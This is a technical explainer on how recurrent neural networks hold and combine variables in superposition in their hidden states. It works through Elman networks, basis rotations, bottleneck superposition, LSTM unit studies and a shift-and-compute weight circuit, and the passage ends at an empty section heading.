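# How recurrent neural networks store and combine variables in superposition in their hidden states

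## What does it mean for a recurrent network to hold variables in superposition?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only record of what came before, so a network trained to repeat back eight inputs must have all eight stored there by the time the last one arrives. Yet the individual numbers in the hidden state often look nothing like the inputs.

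One explanation is that the hidden state contains all the inputs added together, so that each number in it mixes several inputs, and a change of coordinates would separate them. Researchers say such inputs are "in superposition". They also use the word for packing more variables into a vector than it has dimensions. The two cases differ a good deal in what can be recovered from the vector, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

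### The Elman network

The simplest standard recurrent network is the Elman network. At each time t it takes an input vector u(t), updates its hidden state h(t) and produces an output y(t):

h(t) = σ(W_hh h(t−1) + W_uh u(t))

y(t) = W_r h(t)

The three W's are weight matrices that stay fixed after training sets them. W_hh turns the old state into part of the new one, W_uh feeds in the input, and W_r reads out the output. The function σ acts on each entry separately. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) uses tanh, which squashes each entry to between −1 and 1.

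Each entry of h(t) is the activity of one neuron, so the hidden state of a network with N neurons is a point in N-dimensional space. The standard basis of this space has one axis per neuron.

If we drop σ and start from a state of all zeros, the hidden state after two steps is W_hh W_uh u(1) + W_uh u(2). Both inputs are added together in one vector, and the older one has been multiplied by W_hh once. The update rule produces this sum with any weights, but training can affect whether u(1) and u(2) are still recoverable from it.

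A variable, like x in a computer program, is a place in the computation that can hold any value given at run time. For example, "the input two steps ago" might be 1 now and −1 a step later. Older neural models of memory mostly stored a fixed collection of memories, written into the weights in advance. Storing a variable requires a more flexible mechanism, because its value isn't known until the network runs.

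### Two numbers in two neurons

Suppose a hidden state has only two neurons and must hold two numbers, a and b. The obvious scheme gives a to the first neuron and b to the second. Another scheme stores a along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and b along the direction (1, −1)/√2, and adds the results:

h = a (1, 1)/√2 + b (1, −1)/√2 = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the two neurons have activations of about 2.83 and 1.41, neither of which equals a or b. The first neuron's activation would also be 2.83 if a were 1 and b were 3, so that neuron alone isn't enough to determine either variable. But the dot product of h with (1, 1)/√2 is exactly 3, and the dot product with (1, −1)/√2 is exactly 1. This works for any a and b because the two directions are perpendicular, so each dot product depends on only one of the variables.

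Rewriting h in terms of these directions is a change of basis. It changes only how we describe the network's state. Here, it rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

Perpendicular directions are convenient but not necessary. If a is stored along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1)/√2, a dot product with (1, 0) returns a + b/√2 instead of a. Both values can still be recovered by reading with different vectors from the ones used for writing. A dot product with (1, −1) cancels b and returns a, and a dot product with (0, √2) returns b. Such reading vectors exist whenever the storage directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Superposition as a sum means adding several values into one vector along linearly independent directions, so that each can be recovered exactly.

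A recurrent network holds variables in superposition if one fixed set of directions in its hidden state gives the variables' correct values for every input sequence. The directions must be fixed because any vector can be written in any basis, so being able to rewrite a hidden state in new coordinates is not evidence about the network. When this condition holds, Karuvally and colleagues call the set of directions that stores one variable a variable memory. An input made of eight numbers needs a variable memory with eight directions. Each coordinate in a variable memory is a hidden neuron, which behaves like a neuron with a clear meaning, although its activity is spread over many physical neurons.

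The form of σ, however, does depend on the choice of coordinates. Because σ acts on each physical neuron separately, it has its simple form only in the standard basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as this kind of function, makes its directions special. Karuvally and colleagues borrow the term "privileged basis" but use it rather differently, for coordinates they find by analysing the learned weights. Nothing in the architecture favours those coordinates in advance.

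### The older idea of adding up symbols

The idea of storing several labelled values as a sum is much older than current interpretability research. In the 1980s, critics objected that neural networks had no evident way to represent structured information, such as which word is the subject of a sentence and which is the object. Smolensky (1987) answered this objection in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* with the tensor product representation. It assigns a vector to each role in a structure and a vector to each filler, and binds a role to its filler by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The sum of these products represents the whole structure. Multiplying the sum by the reading vector for one role returns that role's filler.

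Smolensky developed the scheme in the longer *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which explicitly describes it in terms of variables and values. Penn's lecture slides on that work, *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, give two conditions under which one can recover the parts of a sum: the vectors are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), or at least linearly independent. These are the two cases of the two-neuron example.

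The drawback of the tensor product is its size. Eight roles and fillers of eight numbers each take 8 × 8 = 64 units. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, replaced the full product with circular convolution, which combines two vectors of equal length into a third of the same length. The width stays fixed however many bound pairs one adds, but the retrieved vector is a noisy version of the original and needs cleaning up.

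Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, showed how to map a family of these schemes onto recurrent networks. Their update rule has the same form as Elman's. Each symbol gets a long random vector (for example, 10,000 entries). At each step, the network multiplies its state by the recurrent matrix, which moves everything already stored to a new "address", and then adds the current symbol's vector. The symbol from K steps ago can be found by undoing the last K multiplications and checking which symbol's vector best matches the result. This would work perfectly if all the vectors involved were perpendicular, but long random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so every other symbol in the sum adds a little noise to the result.

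Frady and colleagues use "superposition" to mean addition, whether or not the parts can be recovered exactly. I suspect much of the confusion starts here, because the same word applies both when the space has enough dimensions to keep the parts separate and when it doesn't.

### A third number

Go back to the two neurons, with a along (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2, and add a third number c along (1, 0). The state becomes

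h = ((a + b)/√2 + c, (a − b)/√2)

The old reading for a now returns a + c/√2, and the old reading for b returns b + c/√2. This time, choosing different reading vectors can't help, because h gives only two equations for three unknowns. For example, the values a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and the values a = 0, b = 0, c = √2 both give the state (√2, 0), so no readout of h, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

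Now suppose we know in advance that at most one of the three numbers is nonzero. A state on the line through (1, 1) must come from a, a state on the line through (1, −1) from b, and a state on the horizontal axis from c. The three lines meet only at zero, so the state (√2, 0) is no longer ambiguous and must mean c = √2. Sparsity, the property that most values are zero most of the time, lets the two-dimensional state hold a third number. Reading the numbers is harder, though, because the reader must first determine which line the state is on, and a fixed set of dot products cannot do that.

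Other restrictions besides sparsity would also help. If a, b and c can each be only −1 or 1, the eight possible combinations land on eight different points. The signs of the two old readings give a and b correctly, and subtracting their contribution from h leaves c. So the claim that three values don't fit in two dimensions applies to values that can be any number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore insist in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a claim about recovery must specify which inputs are possible and what sort of reader is allowed.

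### Bottleneck superposition

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture, that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. We follow Karuvally and colleagues in calling this bottleneck superposition, to keep the two meanings distinct.

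Their test network has no memory and no time steps. It takes a vector x of n features, compresses it to a shorter vector h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a vector of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training penalises the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign.

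With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on their sparsity, S. When the features are never zero, the network stores the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

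The opposite pairs are the easiest to understand. Shi and colleagues work through a single pair in one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer except when both features are 1, because they then cancel and both readouts are 0. At p = 0.1 this scheme accounts for about 89% of the variation in each feature, and the share approaches 100% as p falls. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout accounts for only 50% at every p.

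In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, so a feature leaks into its two neighbours with a factor of 0.31 and into the other two features with a factor of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative leaks. A bias of −0.31 also removes the positive ones, but it shrinks the true signal. The table shows the results for directions of length one. In a trained network, training would determine the balance between removing leaks and preserving the signal.

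| Feature (direction) | Raw reading, only feature 1 on | After bias and ReLU | Raw reading, features 1 and 3 on | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 (72°) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 (144°) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 (216°) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 (288°) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is on, the readout identifies it correctly but gives it too low a value. When features 1 and 3 are both on, their sum points exactly in the direction of feature 2, so the readout gives feature 2 even though feature 2 is off.

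Whether this is a price worth paying depends on how often features coincide. At 90% sparsity none of the five is on about 59% of the time, exactly one is on 33% of the time, and two or more are on 8% of the time. With dense features, collisions happen constantly. Elhage and colleagues also explain why a network without the ReLU never takes the bargain. Its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

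where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network the overlap always costs at least as much as the extra feature gains. The ReLU changes the sums because, when only one feature is on, it makes negative overlap free.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the idea on synthetic data and left open how much of it carries over to real networks. It has nonetheless become a working assumption for research on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) relied on it to train dictionaries of up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active on any one piece of text. The superposition hypothesis predicts this sparsity, but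 the training method also rewards it, so the result is weak evidence that the model itself is organised this way. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

### Telling the two meanings apart

Elhage and colleagues say superposition is present when the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of W are the storage directions. For a and b in two neurons, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which has an inverse. Adding c makes WᵀW a three-by-three matrix with determinant zero, so it has no inverse. By this test, the sum of two numbers that opened the discussion is not superposition.

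The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt also excludes that example from superposition. It requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Turning two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, so they don't overlap. The two criteria give different results for directions that are independent but not perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. Those overlap, so they can count as superposition under the survey's definition, but WᵀW still has an inverse and exact recovery takes only two dot products. Independence seems the more useful criterion for reading a hidden state, because a change of basis can separate the values completely if and only if the directions are independent.

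Karuvally and colleagues write that their hidden neurons "exist in superposition within the RNN hidden state", meaning that they are summed there. They explicitly assume that the network has enough dimensions for every variable it needs, so that it doesn't require bottleneck superposition, and their account of how a network copies and combines variables depends on this assumption. Their main repeat-copy experiment satisfies it, since the network had 128 neurons and only 64 values to store (eight inputs of eight numbers each). The network also couldn't exploit sparsity, because each value is −1 or 1, so none of the 64 is zero once the last input is in.

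The assumption can fail. When they trained a network on the same task with only the 64 neurons their theory requires, it departed from the predicted mechanism, which they attribute to bottleneck superposition. A network is continually short of space in the same way if it must remember inputs for more steps than its state has room for. This is called temporal superposition.

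## Why does a single neuron usually not show a stored variable?

Karuvally and colleagues plotted the hidden state of a network trained on the repeat-copy task, just after the last input had arrived. The neurons' activities showed no visible pattern connected to the inputs. Plotting the same hidden state in the coordinates of the variable memories showed each stored input in its own place. This is to be expected, at least in a linear network, because the outputs don't depend on which directions hold the variables, so training on the outputs doesn't favor the neuron axes.

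### Rotating a linear network

Take the Elman network without σ, and choose any invertible matrix Q. We can build a second network whose state is always g = Qh. To find its weights, multiply the update rule by Q and replace h with Q⁻¹g:

g(t) = (Q W_hh Q⁻¹) g(t−1) + (Q W_uh) u(t)

y(t) = (W_r Q⁻¹) g(t)

This is another linear recurrent network, with different weights but the same output for every input sequence. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses "symmetry" for any transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged.

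If the first network stores *a* in neuron 1 and *b* in neuron 2, and *Q* is a rotation by θ, then the second network's neurons hold *a* cos θ − *b* sin θ and *a* sin θ + *b* cos θ. Each neuron shows a single variable only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. At every other angle, both neurons mix *a* and *b*, and the network is just as accurate.

A penalty on the squared weights, which is common in training, doesn't change this. It discourages some choices of Q, such as those that stretch the state, but a rotation leaves the sum of squares in each weight matrix unchanged. Plain gradient descent also treats all rotations alike, but optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size of each weight separately, so they could in principle favour some axes over others.

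### Two values that trade places

The neurons can even suggest the wrong account of what a network is doing. Suppose a two-neuron network stores a along (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2, as before, and must swap the two values at every step. The state starts at ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Exchanging a and b leaves the first entry alone and reverses the sign of the second, so the recurrent weights are

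W_hh = diag(1, −1)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the network runs as follows.

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Value along (1, 1)/√2 | Value along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |

Someone recording from the neurons would correctly see one constant unit and one that alternates, with no connection between them, but would miss that the network swaps the values of a and b at each step. The swap is visible in the coordinates of a and b, where the recurrent matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

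A standard way to understand a linear system is to find coordinates in which the recurrent matrix is diagonal, because each coordinate then evolves independently. Here the matrix is already diagonal in the neuron axes. If we chose coordinates for their simple dynamics, we would choose these axes and conclude that the network stores a sum and a difference.

The input and readout weights determine which directions in the hidden state correspond to a and b. W_uh writes the two inputs along the two diagonal directions, and W_r reads from the same directions. If we keep W_hh but replace W_uh and W_r with the identity, each neuron holds one input, and the network performs a different task in which it remembers the first number and flips the sign of the second at every step. So we can't identify the variables from the recurrent weights alone, which is why the extraction algorithm of Karuvally and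 colleagues starts from the readout weights.

### What tanh, ReLU and gates change

The symmetry argument needs the network to be linear. With σ restored, the rotated network has the update

g(t) = Q σ(W_hh Q⁻¹ g(t−1) + W_uh u(t))

This has Elman's form only if Qσ(z) = σ(Qz) for every z. Let Q be the change of basis from the swap example, and let z = (2, 0). Applying tanh and then Q gives (0.68, 0.68), while applying Q and then tanh gives (0.89, 0.89). The results differ, so the rotated network is no longer a tanh network with the same behaviour.

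Reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's outputs if the weights are adjusted to match. Neither does reversing the sign of a neuron, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Albertini and Sontag proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (1993) that, for almost all networks of this kind, two networks that give the same outputs for every input sequence have the same number of neurons and differ only by reorderings and sign flips. A network with n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ × n! equivalent versions. With two neurons there are eight, whereas the linear network had a continuous range.

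The proof requires, among other things, that every neuron receive some input directly and that no two neurons have equal or opposite input weights. *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* extends the result to networks that start from any state, provided that for any two different starting states, some input sequence produces different outputs.

For ReLU, *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) gives the permitted changes as reorderings combined with positive rescalings, such as doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Sign flips are not permitted, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by unrolling the recurrent network into a feedforward one with a layer for each time step. The point where ReLU's slope changes marks the axis of each neuron. Every layer reuses the same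 weights, so a matching between two equivalent networks must also be consistent from one step to the next.

These results are less strict when a network has more neurons than it needs. *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks* reduces the known function-preserving changes to three effects on a representation: addition, duplication and scaling. For example, replacing a neuron with two identical copies that each have half the outgoing weight preserves the function. The condition on input weights in Albertini and Sontag's theorem rules out such copies.

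These theorems show that one can't arbitrarily rotate a given tanh network's hidden state without changing what the network computes, but they don't show that its variables lie along the neuron axes. A network may be unique up to reordering and sign flips of its neurons and still store the variable a along (1, 1)/√2.

Rotating the hidden state can also make very little difference, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. With z = (0.2, 0) in the calculation above, the two orders give entries of 0.1396 and 0.1405, which differ by less than 1%, compared with 30% for z = (2, 0). So if a network keeps its activations small and compensates with large readout weights, its hidden state can be rotated, with the weights adjusted to match, and its output will barely change. *Contravariance Theory* likewise notes that weights can be identifiable in principle even when some changes to them barely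 affect the output. Karuvally and colleagues think that σ may play only a minimal role in how their networks encode inputs, which would explain why the hidden state of a tanh network can look as scrambled as that of a linear one.

ReLU is nonlinear even for small activations, because its kink is at zero. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) describes the neuron axes under ReLU as a privileged basis in the architectural sense, because ReLU passes positive activations to the next step and sets negative ones to zero. This pushes stored features towards positive activations.

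Gates give the neuron axes a more direct role. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second vector c of memory cells beside its hidden state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write its update as

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and g is now the candidate for new content. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o each contain one number between 0 and 1 for every cell. The network computes them afresh at each step.

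Suppose an LSTM must keep a and erase b. If each value has its own cell, setting the forget gates to f = (1, 0) achieves this. If the cells instead hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the same setting leaves only the sum, from which neither value can be recovered. No other setting of the forget gates works either, so the network would have to rebuild a through its input path. But if a and b always had to be kept or erased together, the two gates could be equal, which would multiply the whole vector by one number, and a mixed code would work as well as separate cells. Gating should therefore make separate cells advantageous mainly for variables that the network must keep for different lengths of time. The same reasoning applies to the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, because it also blends old and new content separately for each neuron.

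### Single units that do show a variable

Researchers have found readable units in gated networks. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. One cell started high on each new line and slowly decayed until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Many forget gates were open almost all the time, which lets a cell hold its value for long periods.

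These cells were found by looking at activations, which can show that a variable is readable from one cell but not how much the network relies on that cell. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues tested this reliance directly in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They gave a 1,300-unit network trained on Wikipedia text sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy" and checked whether it gave a higher probability to the singular or plural form of the verb. Then they fixed each unit's activation at zero, one unit at a time.

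Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect, bringing accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without unit 988, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun between the subject and the verb. Without unit 776, it fell from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between. The gates let the subject's number into the cell, then protected it from the intervening noun until the verb, which largely fits the argument about lifetimes.

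But removing either unit did little harm when the verb came straight after the subject or after only one or two adverbs. A linear readout from all the other units could also recover the subject's number for a few words, until the next noun replaced it. The network therefore kept short-lived number information in a distributed code and long-lived number information in two units.

The local code seems to arise in more than one network and for more than one grammatical property. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) trained 19 more language models to repeat the test on single units. On grammatical gender agreement, removing 3 of 1,300 units brought performance close to chance.

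In a more recent example, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's three recurrent layers are convolutional LSTMs, whose hidden states consist of channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers call these path channels, and they also use the term for channels that combine several directions.

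The researchers sorted all 96 channels by hand, then erased the memory carried over from the previous step in one group at a time. Erasing it in the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so group size explains only part of the gap.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the channels with linear probes, which are weighted sums of many activations fitted to predict a future move. If the plan lay along oblique directions, a fitted probe should work better than individual channels. But editing the box-movement channels changed the network's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. The 3.8-point difference is only modestly larger than the reported uncertainties of 2.1 and 2.5 points, but the gap was much wider for the player's own movements,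 at 53.2% compared with 20.7%. They think the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, long-term channels hold the second move until the first is over, and short-term channels then hold it. Separate units again store values with different lifetimes. The main analysis covers one trained network, but the researchers found the same kind of channels in four others.

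Twenty-nine channels combine two or more directions and another 21 have no known meaning, so just over half don't show a single clear variable. The part of the network that processes the image has two layers with no nonlinearity, so its intermediate coordinates are arbitrary, and the researchers could interpret the weights only after multiplying the layers together.

### When neurons specialise

Neurons can specialise without gates, so gates can't be the whole explanation. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens in networks where activities can't be negative and both large weights and the average squared activity are penalised.

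Suppose a and b each range from −1 to 1, average zero and are uncorrelated. A neuron that carries only a needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, and so does a neuron that carries only b, so the two offsets add 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. If both variables can be −1 at once, a mixed neuron carrying a + b needs an offset of 2, which adds 2² = 4, so separate neurons use less energy. If a + b never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1, which adds 1² = 1, so mixing uses less energy.

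Whether a neuron mixes variables depends mainly on which combinations of their extreme values occur. If every such combination occurs, the most efficient code gives each neuron at most one variable, even when the variables are correlated. If some are missing, mixing may be more efficient, and in one test removing a single data point was enough to make it so. The exact theorem is for a linear network with no recurrence that has more neurons than variables and must reconstruct the variables perfectly, so it applies to superposition as a sum, not to bottleneck superposition.

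Similar conditions predicted the behaviour of recurrent networks trained to produce two waves. When one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, neurons mixed the two waves. If the second wave is twice as fast as the first, for instance, it is at its maximum whenever the first is at its minimum, so the two are never lowest together. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, nearly every combination of the waves' values occurred and the neurons specialised. The same pattern appeared in networks with linear recurrence and with ReLU.

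Dorrell and colleagues also show how a specialised neuron can look mixed. They trained a recurrent network to track three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron came to track one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seemed to respond to both but actually tracked the third. Some of the unlabelled Sokoban channels might likewise have a clear meaning that nobody has thought to test.

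In the repeat-copy task, each input number is −1 or 1 and every combination can occur, so by this theory a network whose activity is nonnegative and uses energy should store the values in separate neurons. But the networks that Karuvally and colleagues trained use tanh, whose activity can be negative, so a mixed neuron needs no offset. In the swap example, the mixed code's energy is (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2 = a² + b², the same as for two separate neurons.

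## How can a recurrent network store and combine variables step by step?

A network can compute with variables that are mixed across its neurons if its weights mix them in a matching way. Karuvally and colleagues describe a set of weights that stores a series of vectors, shifts them along at each step, and computes new vectors from them. They call it the variable binding circuit, where binding means giving a variable its value.

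The circuit is derived for an Elman network without the activation function σ. In a tanh network with no input and no bias, the all-zero state is a fixed point: the update leaves it unchanged. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so linearizing the network around this state keeps the same recurrent weights W_hh.

### The tasks

The tasks have two phases. In the input phase, which lasts s steps, the network receives one vector of d numbers at each step. In the output phase it receives only zeros, and must produce a new vector at each step according to a fixed rule:

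u(t) = f(u(t−1), u(t−2), …, u(t−s)), for t > s

Each new vector becomes part of the history that the rule uses to compute later vectors, so the sequence can go on forever. Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024) call this a history-dependent dynamical system in *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*.

In repeat copy, f returns the vector from s steps ago, so the inputs a, b, c produce the outputs a, b, c, a, b, c and so on. In the sum rule, f adds the last s vectors. With s = 2 and the inputs 1 and 2, the outputs are 3, 5, 8, 13, as in the Fibonacci sequence.

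For any f, the network needs at most the last s vectors, so the circuit has s variable memories with d directions each. At the end of the input phase, variable 1 holds the oldest vector and variable s holds the newest.

### A matrix that shifts and computes

The circuit builds its recurrent weights from two matrices:

W_hh = Ξ Φᵀ Ξ†

Each column of Ξ is the direction in the hidden state that stores one of the s × d values. Ξ† is the pseudo-inverse of Ξ, and its rows are the reading vectors for those values. Φ is the interaction matrix, which determines how the values change in one step. Whether Φ is transposed in the formula depends on whether one writes the contents of the variables as a row or as a column. In most of their equations, Karuvally and colleagues apply Φ itself to a column of contents, so the formula becomes W_hh = Ξ Φ Ξ†.

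Ξ† first reads the values out of the hidden state, then Φ computes the values for the next step, and Ξ writes them back. The network does all of this in a single multiplication by W_hh, so no neuron has to hold a separated value.

For s = 3, Φ has the rows (0, I, 0), (0, 0, I) and (F₁, F₂, F₃), where I is the identity matrix and each entry is a block of d × d numbers. The first row copies variable 2 into variable 1, and the second copies variable 3 into variable 2. The last row computes

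f = F₁ u(t−3) + F₂ u(t−2) + F₃ u(t−1)

and puts the result in variable 3. The old contents of variable 1 disappear unless F₁ uses them. Longer histories only add more copying rows. Mathematicians call this a companion matrix, and have long used it to write a linear recurrence as repeated multiplication. The new proposal is that trained networks contain such a matrix in disguise.

The readout weights W_r consist of the reading vectors for variable s, so the network's output is always the newest value.

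The two-neuron network that swaps a and b at every step is an example of this circuit for repeat copy, with s = 2, d = 1 and the two diagonal directions as the columns of Ξ.

### Repeating three numbers

With s = 3 and d = 1, the matrix for repeat copy has rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Suppose the hidden state starts at zero and the input weights write each input into variable 3.

| Step | Input | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Required output |
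|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 | a | none |
| 2 | b | 0 | a | b | none |
| 3 | c | a | b | c | none |
| 4 | 0 | b | c | a | a |
| 5 | 0 | c | a | b | b |
| 6 | 0 | a | b | c | c |
| 7 | 0 | b | c | a | a |

At step 2, Φ moves a into variable 2, and the network adds b to variable 3, which is now empty. By step 3, each input is in its own variable. At step 4, a moves from variable 1 to variable 3, where the readout reads it. The arrangement then repeats every three steps. The readout also produces output during the input phase, but this output isn't used in training.

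### Adding two numbers

For the sum rule with s = 2 and d = 1, Φ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first row copies variable 2 into variable 1, and the second puts the sum of both in variable 2. If variable 1 again lies along (1, 1)/√2 and variable 2 along (1, −1)/√2, then W_hh has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Starting with the values 1 and 2 already stored, the network goes through the following states.

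| Step | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.54 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5.66 | −1.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 9.19 | −2.12 |

As in the swap example, the operation is plain only in the variables' own coordinates, where the addition is just the row (1, 1).

### Getting the inputs in

The sum-rule table starts at step 2 because loading the two inputs is a separate problem. Suppose the input weights write each input into variable 2, just as they wrote into the last variable in repeat copy. After the first input, the variables hold (0, 1). Φ turns them into (1, 1), and adding the second input, 2, gives (1, 3) instead of (1, 2), because the network applied f before both variables had their values.

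*Episodic Memory Theory of Recurrent Neural Networks*, an earlier workshop paper (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023), compares the network with a short program for repeat copy. The program rotates a list of variables by one place and replaces the first entry with the new input. A linear network can only add the input to that entry, which gives the same result if the entry is zero. In repeat copy it is always zero, because f returns variable 1, which stays at zero until the last input arrives.

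The workshop paper proposes that W_uh writes into the last variable in every task. In the longer paper, Karuvally and colleagues propose no general form for W_uh. They say it would have to add the new input and suppress the effect of f, and they consider it intractable to find a linear form that does both.

No such form exists for the sum rule, however many neurons the network has. A linear network uses the same weights at every step, so the effect of an input on the output depends only on how long ago the input arrived. But the third number in the sequence is u(1) + u(2), and the fourth is u(1) + 2u(2). The network would therefore have to count u(1) once and u(2) twice, each two steps after it arrives, which a linear network that starts from zero cannot do.

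A nonlinear network could avoid this problem by treating the two phases differently, since in the experiments the inputs are never zero in the first phase and always zero in the second. Karuvally and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter for long-term behaviour, because W_uh acts only during the input phase. That seems fair, but it means the circuit explains how a network uses its variables, and explains how the network stores values in them only in special cases like repeat copy.

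### What the experiments can combine

The sum rule is also unsuitable for experiments because its numbers grow too quickly. Starting from 1 and 2, the twentieth number is 10,946. A tanh neuron's activity can't exceed 1, so it can't grow with them. For this reason, Karuvally and colleagues test only linear rules in which every number, including every result of f, is −1 or 1.

Under these restrictions, each output number must be a copy of one stored number, possibly with its sign reversed. Suppose f computes an output number as a weighted sum of stored values, each of which can be −1 or 1. The largest possible result is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so that sum must be 1. Reversing one stored value changes the result by twice its weight, and the result can only stay the same or change by 2, so every weight must be 0, 1 or −1. Exactly one weight is then 1 or −1, and the others are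 0.

The experiments include three tasks besides repeat copy. Under these rules, an output vector in those tasks can take its entries from several stored vectors, but it can't contain the sum of two stored numbers. So the experiments test whether networks move and rearrange stored values as predicted, and the evidence for adding them is only theoretical.

### Dropping what the rule never uses

Some rules never use part of what the circuit stores. Suppose s = 2 and d = 2, with (p₁, p₂) as the older vector and (q₁, q₂) as the newer one, and the next vector is (−p₁, q₂). The rule uses p₁ and q₂ to compute this vector, and it uses q₁ one step later, when q₁ is the first entry of the older vector. It never uses p₂, so three dimensions are enough instead of four.

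Karuvally and colleagues propose that trained networks leave out unused dimensions, and they call the remaining coordinates the optimised basis. In the repeat copy task, the network eventually outputs every stored number, so it needs all s × d dimensions.

Their formal definition takes the smallest set of dimensions that preserves the rank of Φ (its number of linearly independent rows). This works in the example above, where the rank is 3, but it can fail with longer histories. If s = 3, d = 1 and f returns the latest value, only variable 3 matters. But Φ has rank 2, and removing any one variable reduces the rank to 1, so the definition would keep all three. Storing only what f will use is a sound idea, but the rank condition doesn't always select it correctly.

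### The eigenvalues of repeat copy

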